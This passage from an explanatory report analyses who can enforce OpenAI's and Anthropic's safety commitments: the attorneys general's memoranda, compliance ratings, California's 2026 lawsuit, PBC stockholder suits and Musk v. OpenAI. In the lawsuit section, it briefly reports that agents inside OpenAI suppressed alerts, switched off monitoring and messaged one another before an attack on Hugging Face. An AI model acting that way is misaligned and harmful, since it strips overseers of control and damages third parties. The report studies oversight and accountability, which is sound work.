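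The 21 days begin only when the notice is complete. A notice that arrived at six in the evening on Friday 4 December 2026 would count as filed on Monday 7 December, so the Foundation could consent on 28 December at the earliest. The state may hire experts to study the proposal, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. California gets time to object but no veto, so it would have to persuade a court to stop a change the Foundation still wanted to make. Releasing a model is not on the list of changes that require this notice.

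Senior figures from OpenAI Group must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also supply timely information about its operations. The Group must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward the mission. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes.

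The memorandum is weak as a contract in some respects. It sets no fines. Its parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit Foundation, for which an in-house lawyer at another OpenAI company signed. The Group is not a party, although it has to carry out several of the promises, including the annual report. If the Group refused, California's simplest course would be to sue the Foundation for failing to make its subsidiary comply. However, OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent, and California's promise not to oppose the restructuring depends on OpenAI having disclosed every material fact.

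California also has a reason to enforce leniently, which makes a second enforcer useful. According to the memorandum, OpenAI brings the state thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits, and the first clause keeps the company's headquarters there.

Delaware attached its conditions to a formal statement that it did not object to the restructuring. The conditions are nearly the same as California's, including the annual report, the meetings and the advance notice, but they omit the promise to stay in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, to examine the deal. Her office concentrated on putting the safety mission first, keeping the nonprofit in control, and getting the nonprofit fair treatment in money and access to technology.

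### How well OpenAI had kept its promises by late 2026

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on twenty commitments.

| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation still holds the Class N stock; the OpenAI Charter is still public |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; 21-day notice; directors' training |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
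| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only clause; staff and resources for the Foundation; independent majority |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Committees made up of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | The annual report; a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board |

Paul Christiano's appointment has since met the requirement for a second director. The campaign opposed the restructuring, so its doubts are unsurprising, but most of its ratings are cautious. It could confirm compliance with only five commitments, largely because OpenAI publishes so little. For example, at least four of the meetings with the company's senior staff should have taken place by late November, but nothing about their dates or content is public.

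OpenAI does not appear to have published its first annual report by late November 2026. The natural deadline was 28 October, one year after the restructuring. OpenAI could reply that "at least annually" sets no date for the first report, whereas it had to meet the promise about the second director "within one year". A few weeks' delay matters more than it would in an ordinary year because this report would be the first to cover the escaped agents.

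The Not For Private Gain campaign wants the report to cover eight topics, including when the safety committee learned of each incident and how many staff support the committee. The campaign also asks whether the Foundation would keep its powers after a public offering. Another topic is OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first.

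The agreement does not require any of this detail or an outside audit. It is still stricter than Delaware's PBC statute, which requires a company to report only every two years and only to its stockholders. Enforcers could also use a false statement in a published report to support a claim that OpenAI had misled the public.

### California's lawsuit

California made a claim of that kind on 16 November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit is based on public nuisance (conduct that harms or endangers the community) and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither ground depends on OpenAI's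 mission or its control by a charity, so California could bring a similar case against Anthropic or Google. News reports mention no claim based on the memorandum.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI replies that he is singling it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and that it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

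California moved fairly quickly. It announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The lawsuit came too late to prevent the attack, but a court order could affect how OpenAI runs its next tests.

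The state could easily have missed the warning signs if it relied on the quarterly meetings. The agents had been exchanging messages since 12 May, and OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, so all 70 days could have fallen between two meetings. The memorandum provides for extra meetings when needed, but someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise the problem and tell the state.

Under SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, California can also penalise a developer that breaks its own published safety framework. This gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. The older framework covers models used inside the company and provides for stopping development when a model reaches a critical level of capability, while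 the new one largely covers models deployed outside the company.

### Suing over a PBC's balance

Section 367 of the Delaware General Corporation Law limits who can sue over a PBC board's duty to balance profit against other interests. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares on the day they sue. For a company worth $1 trillion, that means

2% × $1 trillion = $20 billion.

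If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough whenever that is less than 2 per cent. In the same trillion-dollar company, this would be

$2 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0002 per cent.

Listing therefore cuts the threshold by a factor of 10,000. At Anthropic's opening price of $111.50, plaintiffs would need 17,938 shares, or about $100,000 worth each for a group of twenty. OpenAI is unlisted, and at the $852 billion valuation reported in CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, plaintiffs would need about $17 billion in shares. Only the Foundation and a few very large investors could sue, and the Foundation would find it easier to replace the directors.

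Stockholders with enough shares to sue on the company's behalf must normally also have owned shares when the board made the decision, so a critic could not buy stock after a reckless release and then challenge it. They must also ask the board to sue, or show that the directors could not consider the request fairly. They must then overcome section 365's protection for informed and disinterested decisions. A board that released a model without reading the test results would be vulnerable, but a board that read them and put revenue first probably would not be.

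Even a successful suit would probably cost the directors little. Delaware lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and by default it does not treat a failure to balance competing interests as disloyalty or bad faith. Stockholders would mostly seek a court order to stop or change the decision. They would pay their own lawyers at first, although a court may make the company pay if the suit benefits the company.

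According to Not For Private Gain, there was no reported case of anyone enforcing a PBC's mission by May 2025, although the statute was more than a decade old. The people with the right to sue may not want to. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three ultimately resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money, under pressure from the cost of building AI. The delays and pauses at OpenAI in 2026 do not entirely fit that conclusion, but the argument applies strongly to stockholders, who would be suing to make their own company less profitable.

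OpenAI's mission-only clause may be easier to enforce than the duty to balance. Section 367 sets an ownership threshold for stockholders who sue over balancing, but the clause forbids balancing on safety issues. So a small stockholder could argue that the threshold does not apply to a suit over a breach of the charter. No court is known to have decided this.

OpenAI Group's stockholders also have a power that could hinder safety. They cannot choose directors, but they can remove them with two thirds of the votes, as Not For Private Gain explained in November 2025. They can remove at most one third of the board in any twelve months, which would be three directors on a nine-seat board. If the Foundation still had 26 per cent of the votes and opposed a removal, about 90 per cent of the other votes would have to favour it. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. Investors are therefore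 unlikely to use this power often, but a cautious director could still lose a seat.

### Why the public cannot sue

If section 365 let everyone with an interest in the public benefit sue, anyone might have a claim against a company whose mission is to benefit humanity. Some people would want faster releases and others would want none, so directors could face contradictory lawsuits over every model.

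Charity law deals with the same difficulty by appointing one public official to sue on everyone's behalf. California's attorney general can also authorise a private person to sue in the state's name. The PBC statute gives no official this role, so it removes the public's claim and lets only stockholders sue.

People harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary law. A hospital that lost patient records in an attack could claim compensation from the developer if it could prove negligence and trace the damage to the model. But it could not sue on the ground that the directors had neglected the company's mission.

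### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue a careless trustee, so someone else has to enforce the trust. The trust agreement can name that person, and if it doesn't, a court can generally appoint one.

Anthropic's unpublished trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, and gives the same power to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough, according to the 2023 account by Morley and colleagues. They did not give the required percentage or period.

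Neither the company nor its stockholders are well placed to defend safety. The company would normally act through its board, most of which the trustees choose. Stockholders would have more reason to complain about trustees who were too cautious than too lenient. When Jay Kreps's seat stayed empty for months in 2026, the founders' side gained from the delay, and members of the public had no evident way to ask a court to hurry the trustees. A trustee could probably sue the others, but would need the money and the will.

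### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued it in 2024. He claimed that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had enriched themselves at his expense. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

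Musk lost because he waited too long to sue. The time limit was three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, so the cut-off dates were in August 2021 and August 2022. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors agreed in less than two hours that any harm had occurred before those dates. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

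Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it isn't clear that he did. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported an appeal in July by his company xAI, but that was in a separate case about trade secrets.

The verdict settled very little about standing, the right to bring a claim. Enforcing a charity's purpose is traditionally the attorney general's job, so donors cannot do it after making a gift unless they kept the right to. The judge let Musk's claim reach a trial, which may encourage other donors. But the dismissal was based on timing, so it didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose or give other courts a firm rule about who may sue.

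The time limit for filing suit is a serious problem for anyone enforcing a mission. A charity can drift from its purpose through many small steps, none of which seems worth a lawsuit. By the time the pattern is obvious, a court may decide that the period for suing began years earlier.

The case was still useful because it forced people to testify, and most of what is publicly known about the safety committee's delays comes from it. But a billionaire who owned a competing AI company paid for the suit, and few donors without a commercial motive would spend as much.

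### Speed, cost and reach

| Remedy | Who can use it | Speed | Who pays | Can it act before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a notified change at OpenAI | California and Delaware | At least 21 days | In California, the Foundation pays for outside experts | Yes, for changes of control or mission; it does not cover releases |
| Suit under charity law or the 2025 agreements | California and Delaware | Days for an emergency order, often years for a judgment | Taxpayers; OpenAI pays for its defence | Yes, if the state knows in time |
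| Suit for public nuisance or unfair competition | California, against any developer | Filed 118 days after disclosure in 2026 | Taxpayers; the company pays for its defence | Possibly, but the 2026 case followed an attack |
| Suit over a PBC's balance | Stockholders above the threshold | Days for an emergency order, often years for a judgment | The stockholders, at least at first | In theory, but the standard is hard to meet |
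| Enforcement of Anthropic's trust | The company and some large stockholders | Untested | Probably whoever sues | Unlikely, since trustees do not decide releases |
| Donor's suit against a charity | Unsettled | Nearly two years to a verdict in Musk's case | The donor | It did not in Musk's case |

Review by the attorneys general was the slowest item on this list, but it may have been the most effective. California investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half before the restructuring, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The company needed the state's acceptance, so the attorneys general could obtain the mission-only clause and the committee's power to halt releases without winning a lawsuit. They have less bargaining power now that the transaction has closed, although a public offering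 that changed the Foundation's rights would restore some of it.

An emergency order is the only court remedy fast enough to stop a release. Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model on Friday without the safety committee's approval. If Zico Kolter told the California attorney general on Tuesday, the state could ask the San Francisco court for an order by Thursday. The state's argument would be simple because the committee has a right of approval under the agreement, and the judge would not need to assess the model.

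At Anthropic, the person best placed to go to court might be an employee. Many staff own shares worth more than $2 million, so a single engineer could meet the section 367 threshold. The engineer might also know that a release was dangerous before any investor did. But they would have to sue their own employer, probably using confidential information, and persuade a judge within days that no sensible board would approve the release. If the board had read the engineer's warning and voted to go ahead, the suit would probably fail.
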